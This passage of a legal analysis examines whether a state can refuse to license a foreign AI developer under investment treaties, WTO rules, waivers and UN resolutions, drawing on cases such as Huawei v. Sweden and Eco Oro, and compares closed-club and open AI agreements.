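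American and Canadian treaties usually go further by applying national treatment and most-favored-nation treatment to setting up a business. A newcomer could then complain that A had licensed a comparable local developer. It would still struggle to prove its losses, because it would have to show what a business that never existed would have earned.

A developer's position therefore depends heavily on what it had already done in A when it was refused, as the table shows.

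| The developer's position | Discrimination | Fair and equitable treatment | Indirect expropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had nothing in A | Only if the treaty covers entry | Usually no claim | No claim |
| It built a data center while waiting for its first license | Possible | Good mainly if officials gave it specific assurances | Weak if it can rent out or sell the building |
| It had served customers for years before A introduced licensing | Possible | Strongest | Possible if nearly all of the business's value is gone |

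### What the developer would have to prove

National treatment clauses in investment treaties usually apply to investors "in like circumstances". WTO adjudicators compare suppliers mainly by whether they compete, and consider the government's reasons later, under the exceptions. Investment tribunals often consider those reasons as part of the comparison. If A refuses a developer because of a real danger that its rivals do not pose, a tribunal may find that the circumstances are not alike, in which case A needs no exception.

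Discrimination claims tend to succeed when the danger a government cites is a pretext. In *S.D. Myers v. Canada*, an American company wanted to take hazardous waste from Canada to the United States for treatment. Canada closed the border to the waste, and the tribunal found that it had done so to protect Canadian waste companies. A developer would want similar evidence, such as an official's email saying that the license would give local laboratories time to catch up.

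Fair and equitable treatment is the broadest of the standards. It bars a state from acting arbitrarily or unfairly, or from going back on specific assurances that the investor relied on. It does not bar a state from changing its laws, and an AI company can hardly claim that it expected governments never to regulate AI. But the developer would have a serious claim if A's ministry had told it in writing that its security arrangements were adequate, the developer had then built the data center, and A had refused the license a month later without explanation.

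Some treaties weaken the standard by tying it to customary international law, which protects foreigners only against fairly extreme mistreatment. Under those treaties, the developer would need to show more than that the refusal was a poor decision.

Indirect expropriation requires the loss of most of the investment's value, so losing one product is not enough. If A refuses the developer a license but lets the subsidiary rent its data center to a licensed company, the investment may keep much of its value. A can also argue that it was exercising its police powers, meaning its ordinary right to regulate for the public good without compensating those it regulates. Under many newer treaties, non-discriminatory rules that protect public health or safety only rarely amount to expropriation. A safety licensing rule that applies to everyone fits that description well.

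### Huawei v. Sweden

The most relevant case arose from Sweden's auction of 5G licenses. Sweden used the license conditions to exclude the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, because Swedish security services feared harm to the country. Huawei supplied the mobile operators that applied for the licenses but did not apply itself.

Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) gives the company's account of events. Huawei opened a research office near Stockholm in 2000 and later sold equipment to all the major Swedish operators. In January 2020 Sweden changed its law to require the telecommunications regulator, PTS, to consider national security and consult the Security Police and the Armed Forces before granting licenses. PTS had advised against writing security conditions into individual licenses and preferred general rules for the whole industry.

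PTS invited the operators to the auction in April 2020. In May it said publicly that it currently saw no reason to exclude particular suppliers. According to one of the operators, the security agencies said again on September 3 that their assessment had not changed. On September 30 the agencies recommended excluding Huawei. The operators had from October 5 to 9 to comment, and Huawei had no chance to comment.

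On October 20 PTS decided that operators could not use new products from Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese company, in the central functions of their 5G networks, and had to remove existing ones from those functions by January 1, 2025. The licenses run until the end of 2045. PTS explained that the products "may harm Sweden's security". Huawei complained that PTS had identified no specific threat. It also pointed out that its main global competitor, Ericsson, is Swedish. Ericsson's chief executive, however, publicly criticized the decision.

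Huawei challenged the decision in the Swedish courts, which suspended it for a few weeks and then let the auction go ahead. JURIST's *Sweden court upholds 5G sales ban against Chinese telecom giant Huawei* (2021) reports that the Stockholm Administrative Court upheld the ban in June 2021. An appeal court also upheld it a year later.

#### A treaty without a security clause

Huawei based its claim on China's first bilateral investment treaty, signed with Sweden in 1982. The *Agreement on the mutual protection of investments* (Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 1982) has only nine articles. It requires fair and equitable treatment, most-favored-nation treatment and compensation for expropriation. It has no security exception or general exceptions.

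The treaty originally gave investors no right to sue either. China had not yet joined ICSID, so the two governments agreed in an exchange of letters to add arbitration if it did. The 2004 *Protocol Amendment to the Agreement on Mutual Protection of Investments* between Sweden and China added arbitration sixteen years before the 5G decision, but it did not add a security clause.

The treaty also does not mention national treatment, so Huawei relies on the most-favored-nation clause. Sweden promised national treatment to investors from Hong Kong in 1994, and Huawei argues that Sweden must treat Chinese investors equally well. The 1982 treaty exempts advantages that Sweden gave other countries in earlier bilateral agreements, but the Hong Kong treaty came later. Sweden could object that Hong Kong has belonged to China since 1997, so Hong Kong investors do not come from a "third State", which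 the clause requires them to do.

Wolters Kluwer's *Same but Different?* reports that the Swedish Supreme Court held in June 2026 that a most-favored-nation clause can import arbitration terms from another treaty. The judgment supports Huawei's argument, although it does not bind Huawei's tribunal. Tribunals disagree sharply about importing arbitration terms, but importing a standard of treatment, as Huawei wants to do, is less controversial.

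Huawei claims that Sweden denied it national treatment and fair and equitable treatment, and indirectly expropriated its investment. In an early estimate, it put its lost revenue for 2021 to 2025 at 5.2 billion Swedish kronor (about €520 million), excluding the remaining 20 years of the licenses. Compensation for lost business normally depends on profit rather than revenue.

#### Why the tribunal kept the case together

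Sweden asked the tribunal to decide two objections before hearing the rest of the case. The tribunal refused in March 2023 and explained why in ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023). It stressed that it was deciding only how to manage the case efficiently, so Sweden could still win on both objections.

Sweden's first objection was that the treaty protects only what Chinese investors own directly, and that Huawei owned its Swedish company through a Dutch subsidiary. The tribunal answered that the treaty's plain text "does not appear" to limit protection to a particular ownership structure.

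Sweden also argued that Huawei never had a right to take part in 5G. Huawei had supplied older networks, but nobody could run a 5G network without a license that Sweden controlled. Huawei replied that its contracts with operators covered 5G, and that the ban also damaged its business in older networks and its prospects in future ones. The tribunal found Sweden's objection too closely connected with the rest of the case to decide separately, because the tribunal would have to study the Swedish licensing rules, the contracts and the effects of the ban.

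A could similarly argue that selling one generation of models in A gives an AI developer no automatic right to sell the next. The developer would answer with signed contracts that promise customers access to future models. Contracts became important in Huawei's case too. In July 2023 the tribunal ordered the company to disclose them, including one that the tribunal described as "awarded but not signed" (ICSID 2023), and an unsigned contract is weak evidence of an investment.

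The hearing took place in London from November 25 to December 5, 2024. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set June 2025 as the deadline for the last submissions on costs. UNCTAD's *Sweden*, the UN trade and development body's list of cases, shows the case as pending. No award appears to be public as of early December 2026.

#### Huawei's chances

Du (2022), in *Huawei Strikes Back*, expects Huawei to have difficulty winning its treaty claim against Sweden. In his view, the outcome depends on whether Sweden acted to protect national security and whether its decision was reasonable, non-discriminatory and proportionate. If both are true, Sweden breached none of the treaty's standards, even though the treaty has no security clause. Tribunals usually defer to governments on whether a security risk exists, and a tribunal would probably accept that a threat to 5G networks is a security risk.

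Proportionality is a more open question. Huawei argues that Sweden had milder options than a ban. The United Kingdom tried one of these, having a special center inspect Huawei's hardware and software from 2010. Du reports that the inspectors never found a backdoor, but that the center's oversight board repeatedly found significant problems in how Huawei developed software. Each side can use this record, since it shows that inspection is possible but that years of it may not remove the doubt. AI inspectors could easily end up in the same position, finding no hidden loyalty to C's government in a model but unable to rule it out.

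Du wrote before Sweden had presented its evidence. His forecast seems right about the reason for the ban, but Sweden's process is harder to defend. Huawei had done business in the country for 20 years, and the regulator excluded it by name without hearing its side, a few months after saying it saw no reason to exclude anyone. If Huawei wins anything, fair and equitable treatment seems the most likely ground. The expropriation claim looks weaker because Huawei kept its Swedish company and could still sell other products.

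### Canada's security reviews

Global Telecom Holding, an Egyptian company, financed a new Canadian mobile operator. It held most of the economic interest but not voting control, because Canadian law restricted foreign control of telecommunications companies. After Canada relaxed the law, Global Telecom tried to take control by converting its shares, but did not obtain clearance in a national security review. It claimed compensation under the treaty between Canada and Egypt.

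In March 2020 the tribunal rejected the claims, with one arbitrator dissenting. According to Du, it considered only how Canada had conducted the review, not whether Canada's security concerns were genuine or rational. *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, an alert from the law firm White & Case, also describes the tribunal as significantly deferential to Canada.

Huawei's position is stronger than Global Telecom's because Huawei lost existing customers, while Global Telecom wanted more control over a business in which it already had a stake. But if tribunals follow the *Global Telecom* approach, showing that its equipment is safe will help Huawei little, and it will have to focus on challenging Sweden's procedure. An AI developer that A refuses on security grounds should expect the same.

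In June 2025 Canada ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to cease all its operations in the country, because Chinese law obliges the company to assist the state's security services. Hikvision challenged the order in the Canadian courts and threatened a claim under the Canada–China investment treaty. The case resembles A's second refusal, in which A fears that a rival government could control the developer, except that Canada was closing an existing business.

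The treaty may prevent Hikvision from getting a hearing because, as Du explains, it excludes decisions under the Investment Canada Act, the country's foreign investment law, from investor-state arbitration. Canada used that Act against Hikvision. Du thought Huawei could avoid this obstacle if it challenged Canada's 5G ban, which would rest on a different law. Hikvision might argue that the treaty excludes only decisions about whether to admit an investment, not an order to close one.

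The law A uses to refuse the developer could be just as important. If A's treaty with C excludes foreign investment reviews, A might avoid arbitration by refusing the developer through such a review. If A refused under an AI licensing law instead, the developer could probably still challenge the decision unless the treaty also excluded licensing decisions.

### Coupang and South Korea

Coupang is an American online retailer whose main business is in South Korea. After a data breach there, some of its American investors gave notice of a dispute under the US–Korea trade agreement. White & Case reports that the investors accuse South Korea of treating Coupang's subsidiary more harshly than comparable Korean and Chinese companies. The dispute is about how severely a state may enforce its rules against a foreign company, since South Korea has not barred Coupang from its market.

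A developer could make a similar complaint about safety rules. Suppose its model leaked customers' private files, and A suspended its license for a year after giving a local competitor only a warning for a similar leak. A would have to give a reason other than nationality for the difference, such as a larger leak or an attempt to hide it.

Fair and equitable treatment would help Coupang's investors less than it might help Huawei. Lightfoot and colleagues explain that the US–Korea agreement limits this protection to the minimum standard in customary law, while the China–Sweden treaty promises "fair and equitable treatment" without that limit. Coupang's investors therefore have good reason to stress discrimination.

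### How the wording of a security clause changes the result

Two tribunals reached different results on the same decision by the Indian government. In 2005 the Indian company Devas agreed to lease satellite capacity, including radio spectrum, from Antrix, an Indian state-owned company. In 2011 the government had the contract annulled, saying that it needed the spectrum for the military and other public purposes. Devas's Mauritian shareholders and another shareholder, the German company Deutsche Telekom, brought separate claims under different treaties.

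The treaty with Mauritius excused action "directed to" protecting India's essential security interests. In 2016 the tribunal applying that treaty attributed 60% of the annulment to security and excused India for that part, but India still had to compensate the investors for the rest. The treaty with Germany excused restrictions only "to the extent necessary" to protect those interests. Deutsche Telekom's tribunal accepted that the annulment was directed at security, though Du notes that the tribunal openly doubted whether the concern was genuine. It then asked whether security required the annulment, and in 2017 it rejected India's defense.

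The wording explains much of the split, since a measure can aim at security without being needed for it. Differences in the arbitrators, evidence and arguments may also have contributed. If A had a treaty like the one with Mauritius, the developer would have to show something like bad faith, or that the refusal had nothing to do with security. Under the German wording, it could also propose milder measures, such as keeping its models out of government offices.

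The tribunal in *Seda v. Colombia* considered a far stronger clause. American investors were building a hotel and apartment complex near Medellín when Colombian prosecutors moved to seize the land, which they linked to drug traffickers. The US–Colombia trade agreement allows measures that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security. A footnote adds that if a state invokes the clause in arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". In 2024 the tribunal applied the clause and dismissed the claims.

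The Colombian footnote matters because the word "considers" does not by itself rule out all review. In Djibouti v. France (2008), the International Court of Justice interpreted a similar phrase in another kind of treaty and held that a state must still use such a power in good faith. WTO panels have also decided for themselves whether an emergency exists. With the footnote, a tribunal has almost nothing left to decide. The US–Korea agreement has the same footnote, so South Korea could in theory invoke it against Coupang's investors, although describing a retailer's data breach as a threat to national security would look odd.

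| Treaty | What the security clause covers | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| China–Sweden | No clause | *Huawei* pending |
| India–Mauritius | Action "directed to" protecting essential security | India excused for 60% of the annulment |
| India–Germany | Restrictions "to the extent necessary" for essential security | Defense rejected |
| Canada–China | What a state "considers necessary", but only for arms traffic, nuclear weapons, war or another emergency | Hikvision has threatened a claim |
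| US–Colombia | What a state "considers necessary", with a footnote that binds the tribunal | Claims dismissed |

Without a security clause, A could still argue, as Du expects Sweden to, that a reasonable security decision does not breach any treaty standard. If that failed, A could plead necessity under customary international law, but it would have to prove that the refusal was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. States rarely meet this test, and A would probably fail it if inspections or a ban limited to sensitive users could have reduced the danger enough.

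### Whether a valid defense removes the duty to pay

In *Eco Oro v. Colombia*, a tribunal held that a state with a valid exception may still owe compensation. Eco Oro, a Canadian company, had a concession to mine gold in a high mountain wetland that supplies water to Colombian cities. Colombia banned mining in such wetlands, but took years to set their boundaries and sent the company conflicting signals.

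In 2021 the majority found that the ban was a legitimate use of Colombia's police powers and so not an expropriation, but that Colombia's inconsistent conduct breached the minimum standard of treatment. Colombia relied on an exception in its trade agreement with Canada, under which nothing in the agreement prevents a state from adopting measures needed to protect the environment. The majority held that Colombia was free to adopt the ban but still had to compensate the company.

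Canada had told the tribunal that it read the exception as Colombia did, so the majority adopted a reading that both governments opposed. The majority's reading has some basis in the text, since having to pay for a measure does not literally prevent a state from adopting it. But investment tribunals rarely order a state to repeal a law, so an exception that does not remove the duty to pay gives the state almost no protection. In 2024 the tribunal awarded Eco Oro no damages because the company could not prove its losses.

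Other rulings support A. India did not have to pay for the part of the annulment that the tribunal attributed to security. In *LG&E v. Argentina*, which arose from Argentina's economic collapse, a tribunal held in 2006 that the state owed nothing for losses during the 17 months when a treaty exception applied. These tribunals treated the exception as removing the breach, so no compensation was due.

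The UN commission that codified the customary necessity defense left open whether a state that relies on it must still pay for the losses it causes. A would therefore be safer with an exception in the treaty itself, and safest if that exception states that no compensation is due for measures it covers.

National law may require payment even where a treaty does not. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* (Xu, 2026) reports that a Copenhagen court awarded damages to the network operator TDC NET, which had to remove Huawei's equipment. The court held that the removal went beyond regulation. TDC NET is a Danish company and won under Danish law, so the judgment is weak evidence about treaty claims. But it suggests that A could face claims from local companies that built their products on a foreign developer's model and suddenly have to replace it.

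### The three refusals before an investment tribunal

If A refuses the developer because C has not joined the AI agreement, the developer can complain that A treats it worse than developers from member states. The China–Sweden treaty allows a state to favor its partners in a customs union or free-trade area, but an AI agreement is neither. A could argue that companies under international inspection are not in like circumstances with companies outside it. This argument is persuasive unless the developer offers to accept the same inspections. A general rule is less likely to breach the standard of fair and equitable treatment than a decision about one company, but A could still breach that standard by encouraging the developer to build a data center and then closing it almost at once. A wind-down period of a year or two would reduce this risk considerably.

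The treaty matters most when A refuses a developer because it fears a rival government. If the treaty has a footnote like Colombia's, A would almost certainly win. If it has no security clause, A would rely on the deference that tribunals usually show, and the developer would attack the procedure. A should therefore explain its concerns to the developer, let the developer reply and propose safeguards, and record why those safeguards are not enough. A can do this without revealing its intelligence sources.

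A must also apply its concern consistently. China's intelligence law obliges Chinese organizations to cooperate with the state, but White & Case points out that an American law, the CLOUD Act, also requires companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they operate. If A refused a Chinese developer solely because of the intelligence law while licensing American developers, it would have to explain why it considers the Chinese government more dangerous than the American one. A tribunal would probably accept an explanation based on the Chinese government's past conduct, such as attacks on A's networks.

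A refusal based on a failed safety evaluation is the hardest to challenge, as it is at the WTO. A acted on evidence about this developer, and discrimination and expropriation are difficult to prove when domestic firms face the same test. The developer's best chance is to challenge how A ran the test. The developer might show that A changed the passing score after seeing the results, refused to disclose which tasks the model had failed, or let a local developer fix similar faults and try again.

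## Whether an international AI agreement changes the legal answer

An international agreement that obliges A to refuse the developer does not by itself answer C's complaints, because C did not accept the agreement and a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not consented to it. To change its legal position toward C, A needs a further legal basis, such as a waiver from WTO members or a binding UN resolution. The agreement does help A somewhat against another member, here called State B, because B accepted the same rules.

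### Between members of the agreement

Members of the agreement could still have disputes. For example, if country A refuses to license a developer from country B under the agreement's safety rules, B could complain at the WTO. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets rules for how treaties work, has two articles on conflicts between treaties.

Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers successive treaties on the same subject. If two states belong to both treaties, the earlier one applies only as far as it is compatible with the later one, so the AI agreement would prevail over GATS between them. Negotiators can reverse this order by writing that the new treaty is subject to the old one. Article 41 lets some parties to a multilateral treaty modify it among themselves if the treaty allows such changes. If the treaty neither allows nor prohibits them,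 the change must not affect the other parties' rights or defeat the purpose of the treaty as a whole.

The WTO's Appellate Body resisted this way of changing trade obligations in *Peru—Agricultural Products*. Peru charged an extra duty on certain farm imports when world prices fell below a floor. In a free trade agreement signed in December 2011, Guatemala accepted that Peru "may maintain its Price Range System", but it later challenged the duty at the WTO. According to *Waiving WTO Rights in an FTA?* (2014), a post on a trade-law blog, Peru argued that the agreement had modified WTO law between the two countries under Article 41. The panel did not decide the point because the agreement was not yet in force.

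On appeal, Peru argued that the agreement should guide the interpretation of the WTO rules. The WTO's Appellate Body answered in 2015 that the purpose of interpretation is to find the common intention of all the members, and that interpretation could not turn "shall not maintain" into "may maintain". Otherwise one rule would mean different things for different members. The Appellate Body added that WTO law's own rules on amendments, waivers and regional trade deals take priority over Article 41 and the other general rules of the Vienna Convention.

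The Appellate Body did not need that last remark to decide the case. Peru had not ratified the agreement, and the text was ambiguous because one paragraph confirmed both countries' WTO rights and the next gave the agreement priority over them. Still, a future panel would probably follow the remark. Another post on the same blog, *Peru--Agricultural Products* (2015), reaches the same result from Article 41 itself, reasoning that the WTO treaty sets out how members may amend it and so implicitly prohibits other methods. Some trade scholars disagree, and would let a government rely on a clear modification if the free trade agreement met the WTO's conditions for such agreements.

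An AI agreement would not meet those conditions. For services, Article V of GATS requires a regional agreement to cover a substantial range of sectors and remove substantially all discrimination between its members, without raising the overall barriers that outsiders face. A treaty about licensing one industry is far too narrow to qualify. If members put their AI rules into a larger regional trade agreement, Article V could even help the developer from C, because it extends the agreement's benefits to a foreign-owned company that is incorporated in a member state and does substantive business there. The subsidiary in A is such a company.

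More simply, members can promise in the AI agreement not to bring WTO complaints about refusals that the agreement requires, and set up their own procedure for disputes. A WTO panel might hear B's complaint anyway, but B would break the AI agreement by bringing it.

### Toward states outside the agreement

Both Vienna rules protect C. Under Article 30, if one state belongs to both treaties and the other to only one, the treaty they share governs their relations, so GATS governs relations between A and C. Under Article 41, A and B could not change GATS in a way that affects C's rights.

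This can leave A with two conflicting duties. If the AI agreement requires A to refuse every developer from a non-party, and GATS forbids A to do so, A remains bound by both. Negotiators can avoid this conflict by permitting members to refuse such developers instead of requiring them to.

The agreement may still be useful as evidence. In a dispute that ended in 2006, the European Communities defended their slow approval of genetically modified crops partly by citing the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which none of the three complainants had ratified. The panel held that it had to take another treaty into account only if that treaty bound all WTO members, though it could consult other treaties to learn what words ordinarily mean. A could make similarly limited use of the AI agreement, citing it to show that many governments take the danger seriously. That would help A prove that its aim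 is important, but not that it has to exclude the developer from C.

### A waiver from WTO members

WTO members can suspend a rule by granting a waiver. The WTO's founding agreement requires "exceptional circumstances" and an end date, and members must review any waiver that lasts longer than a year. Three-quarters of the members can approve a waiver, but since 1995 members have tried to reach consensus before voting, so one determined government can delay it considerably.

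The closest precedent is the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme that began in January 2003 to stop rebel movements from paying for wars with rough diamonds. Participating governments certify their diamond exports and should not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. Its rules are not legally binding, so each participant enforces them through its own laws.

Most legal commentators thought that GATT's exceptions covered these trade bans, but there were doubts about the bans on non-participants. Those bans stopped all rough diamonds from non-participants, even from countries with no conflict, and gave exporters no chance to prove by other means that their stones were conflict-free. The bans were complete mainly to persuade more countries to join the scheme, which is not a purpose listed in the general exceptions. C could raise the same objections to an AI agreement that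 excludes its developers.

Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone requested a waiver in November 2002, and WTO members granted it six months later. According to the White House's *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003), the waiver suspends GATT's most-favored-nation rule, its ban on import and export restrictions, and its rule that such restrictions must not discriminate. It applies only to measures needed to stop trade with non-participants, and any WTO member can use it by notifying the organization. The decision does not settle whether governments needed a waiver. The European Communities and Switzerland believed they did not, but joined the waiver for legal certainty. A country harmed by the trade measures can still ask for consultations or start a dispute. Members extended the waiver for another six years in December 2024, according to the WTO's *Annual Report*.

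A could model its ban on developers from non-parties on the American diamond law. That law took effect only when the president certified that a WTO waiver or a binding UN Security Council decision was in force, and it stays in effect only while one of them is. With the same condition, A would never have to choose between its AI law and its trade duties, but it would have no ban until other governments agreed to a waiver or a Security Council decision.

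Getting WTO members to agree to a waiver would be much harder for AI than it was for diamonds. An AI waiver would have to suspend duties under GATS as well as GATT. That is possible in principle, since the meeting agenda in Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) includes a services waiver that runs from 2011 to 2030. But that waiver lets members favor the world's poorest countries, which few governments would oppose, while an AI waiver would let members shut some countries out. The Kimberley participants also accounted for nearly all trade in rough diamonds, so few exporters had reason to object. If C has a large AI industry, it would object, and its trading partners might support it. American opposition in December 2002 delayed a waiver on exports of generic medicines by eight months. Supporters of an AI waiver could force a vote, but they would need 125 of the WTO's 166 members.

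The Kimberley Process also shows how such a scheme can become outdated. It has grown to 60 participants representing 86 countries, according to the UN General Assembly's *Los diamantes como factor que contribuye a los conflictos* (2025), a draft resolution. But participants decide by consensus, and the definition of conflict diamonds remains very narrow because they have not reached one, according to *EU Statement* from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The November 2025 meeting ended without agreement on widening the definition, and according to the EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), participants could not even discuss diamonds from Russia, which produces about a third of the world's supply. AI changes much faster than diamond mining. If every member of an AI agreement had to approve each new safety test, the agreement could exclude outsiders based on tests that no longer measured the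 main dangers. A would then find it harder to argue that the exclusion was necessary.

### The Montreal Protocol's limits on outsiders

Supporters of a closed agreement often have in mind the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. Under Article 4, parties had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop exporting to them. The bans kept producers from moving to countries outside the treaty and gave those countries a reason to join. Every UN member eventually joined, and no government challenged the bans under GATT or at the WTO.

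The absence of a challenge is weak legal evidence, because a country that joined no longer had anything to challenge. The chemicals also differ from AI services. A ton of a banned refrigerant does the same damage whoever makes it, so stopping the trade reduced the harm directly, but a model from a careful developer in C may be no more dangerous than a licensed one from B.

Article 4 also had an often overlooked exception. Parties could trade with a non-party if their annual meeting found that the non-party fully complied with the treaty's controls and had supplied data to prove it. An AI agreement could copy that clause, so that developers from C could apply for licenses if C ran equivalent inspections without joining. This would make a membership rule much less arbitrary, but it would not help a careful developer whose government had no such system.

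### Recognizing other states' licenses

If B has already tested a developer, A may want to accept B's license instead of repeating the tests. Article VII of the WTO's services treaty allows a member to recognize licenses that a particular country has granted, either by agreement with that country or on its own initiative, even though this gives some foreign suppliers an easier route than others.

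The permission comes with conditions. If A recognizes licenses under an agreement, it must give other interested WTO members an adequate opportunity to negotiate accession to it or to negotiate a comparable agreement. If A acts alone, it must let any other member show that its licenses deserve recognition too. A must also notify the WTO, and it may not use recognition to discriminate between countries in applying its licensing standards or as a disguised restriction on trade.

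C gets a chance to negotiate, but no guarantee of success. A could turn C down because C has no inspectors or because its safety tests are much weaker. A would have a weak case if it refused to negotiate or demanded something unrelated to safety, such as support in a border dispute.

Article VII is about how a developer proves that it meets A's standards. It lets A accept B's tests of a developer, but it does not expressly permit A to refuse to test anyone else. A's own authority should therefore also offer to examine the developer from C against the same standards. *MFN and the GATS* suggests that the interpretation of Article VII may determine how GATS resolves the tension between opening markets to selected partners and opening them to everyone. There is no case law on an agreement like this one, so A should not assume that a panel would interpret the permission broadly.

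### Standards from a body that anyone can join

A could also defend its safety tests as international standards. For goods, under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a product rule is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it serves a recognized purpose and follows a relevant international standard. C could try to rebut this presumption, but would bear the burden of doing so. International standards also carry some weight under the interim test for services licensing in Article VI of GATS.

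*US—Tuna II* (2012) addressed which bodies can write such standards. The United States restricted the use of a "dolphin-safe" label on tuna. Mexico argued that the United States should have used the definition from the AIDCP, a regional dolphin conservation agreement to which both countries belonged. The WTO panel required a standardizing organization to be open to "the relevant national body of every country", and found that the AIDCP qualified. The Appellate Body reversed the finding that the AIDCP qualified.

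The difficulty was that a new country could join only if the existing parties agreed to invite it. Mexico described this as a formality. *Tuna* (2012), another blog post, notes that Mexico had to prove that any WTO member that expressed interest would automatically be invited, and could not. The post also points out that the WTO itself would fail this test, since its members negotiate with each applicant before admitting it.

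Most security-minded AI agreements would fail this test for the same reason, because their members would want to vet applicants. The test is also stricter than Article VII's, which requires only an opportunity to negotiate. An agreement could therefore have a sound basis for recognizing its members' licenses even if its safety tests did not count as international standards.

Members can avoid this problem by asking a body such as the International Organization for Standardization, which is open to standards bodies from all countries, to write the public part of the tests, while keeping inspections and secret test questions within the agreement. A could then cite an international standard, but only for the public part. This process would be slower, and members would lose some control, since C's experts could help write the standard and might try to weaken it.

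### A binding UN resolution

A Security Council resolution would be the strongest tool, because it could bind C as well and would let A rely on the UN Charter paragraph of the security exceptions. Obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other treaty, so a resolution could also help A defend against an investment claim.

For states to rely on the trade-law exception for UN Charter obligations, a Security Council resolution on AI would have to oblige them to act. The Council ordered states not to import uncertified diamonds from Angola in 1998 and from Sierra Leone in 2000, and a government that obeyed could rely on the exception. Resolution 1459 of 2003 expressed support for the Kimberley Process diamond certification scheme but created no duty, which is one reason the scheme's participants wanted a WTO waiver.

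UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, is a closer model for an AI agreement. It requires every state to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require every state to license advanced AI developers, and C could no longer object that it had never accepted licensing. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so one that hurt either country's developers has almost no chance of passing. If the Council required states to license only safe developers, A could rely on the resolution to refuse an unsafe developer, but not to refuse a safe one because of where it is based.

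### Changing investment treaties

None of the WTO tools stops the developer from suing under an investment treaty, since a waiver suspends trade rules only.

Members of the AI agreement could amend every investment treaty between them with a single text that bars investors from member states from bringing claims over licence refusals under the agreement. Governments used this technique in a 2014 UN convention that applies transparency rules to older investment treaties. An explicit text is safer than relying on Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers successive treaties on the same subject. Tribunals have often rejected the argument that EU treaties displaced older investment treaties between EU states, partly because they found that the two did not cover the same subject.

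A has to negotiate with C, and two existing clauses could serve as models. The CPTPP, the Pacific trade agreement, lets a government block investor-state claims against its tobacco control measures. NAFTA, the former North American agreement, gave trade obligations in certain environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, priority over its own rules, as long as a government chose the reasonably available way of complying that conflicted least with NAFTA. C might accept a similar clause if it wanted the same freedom to refuse developers from A.

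If C declines, A can end the investment treaty, but most such treaties protect existing investments for ten years or more after termination. The developer's data center would remain covered for longer than most AI models stay in use.

Even a carve-out for another treaty protects a state only if that treaty requires the measure. When Canada closed its border to hazardous waste in the *S.D. Myers* case, it cited the Basel Convention, which restricts trade in such waste with non-parties, including the United States. The tribunal observed that the convention allowed parties to make separate arrangements with non-parties, and that Canada already had one with the United States. If the AI agreement allowed A to arrange inspections with C, the developer could similarly argue that the agreement did not require A to refuse it.

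### A closed club or an open system

Governments could design an AI agreement as a closed club, in which members license only developers from member states. They could also design it as an open system, in which developers from any country can qualify if they pass the same tests and admit inspectors.

The first security argument for the club is that a developer in C cannot guarantee its own promises. It may sincerely offer to admit inspectors, but C's government can turn them away, seize the model's weights, or order the company to lie about both. Only C can promise not to do these things, and states normally make such promises by treaty. The developer could also use its income from a safe, inspected product in A to train a much more dangerous model in C, and A's licensing authority might never find out.

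Another advantage of the club, Trager and colleagues argue, is that the threat of losing access to members' AI markets gives every state a reason to join and keep complying. If developers from C can get licenses even if C stays out, C can benefit from the market without accepting any limits on what it builds itself, and its companies will have no reason to press it to join. Trager and colleagues also suggest that a small group could start the club and add members later, since a few governments can reach agreement sooner.

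A club can keep its most sensitive tests from rival governments, but it has to admit rivals to grow. Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use a monitoring organization to gain access to leading laboratories' technology. An open system could license a developer from country C without giving C's government a seat in the monitoring organization.

The open system is easier to defend legally because it judges each developer on its own conduct. A does not have to justify excluding a company that has the same safeguards as a licensed competitor. C also can't propose individual licensing, its best example of a milder measure, because A has already adopted it. The United States successfully defended its shrimp import ban partly by admitting qualifying shipments from uncertified countries.

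An open system can address much of the security concern through conditions on the license. A could require access to every site where the developer trains models above a certain size, including sites in C, and written consent from C's government. If C withdrew its consent, A could suspend the license. Both sides would need to accept the inspectors. Trager and colleagues propose a service for member states in which the international organization monitors firms directly, and one possibility is to extend it to outsiders that agree to it.

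These conditions would not catch a secret project that C's government ran through another company. Club membership might not catch it either, although a treaty could give inspectors wider rights across the country.

A can ask for the cooperation it needs to check a developer. But if a developer from C has passed every check, it is hard to justify refusing the developer a license merely to press C to join the agreement. Governments that think this pressure is essential should seek a waiver or accept that they may lose a WTO case.

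For most purposes, the open system with strict conditions looks like the better design because it keeps the inspections and gives up mainly the leverage. This depends on how many outside governments would let inspectors in. If almost none would, the open system would exclude nearly the same developers as the club. C would then argue that it was a club in disguise, and A would have to show that it had no other way to check those developers.

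### How the design changes each refusal

| Reason for refusing | Closed club | Open system |
|---|---|---|
| C has not joined the agreement | The rule itself requires the refusal; A probably needs a waiver or an exception | Not a permitted reason; A must examine the developer |
| A rival government could control the developer | A refuses without an inquiry if that government is outside the club, but has no ground if it is a member | A asks every applicant who can direct its work, and decides on the evidence |
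| The developer failed a safety evaluation | The developer from C never reaches the test | Every applicant takes a comparable test, and A can rely on the result |

The choice between a club and an open system matters most when A's only reason for refusing a licence is that C has not joined the agreement. In a club, A would refuse even if the developer offered to accept inspections, which makes the refusal look arbitrary. In an open system, A would respond to that offer by examining the developer. A might still refuse, for instance because C's law forbids the developer to show foreigners its training records, but it would then be refusing because it lacked information about this developer.

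A country's membership is a poor guide to whether a rival government could misuse its developers. A rival might join the agreement to gain market access, while a friendly country might stay out because it dislikes international inspections. The club would then license a developer A fears and refuse one A trusts. Under either design, A therefore needs a separate power to refuse developers on security grounds, and the agreement should say that members keep this power. If A used it against a developer from C during a serious crisis, the security exception could excuse the refusal under either design.

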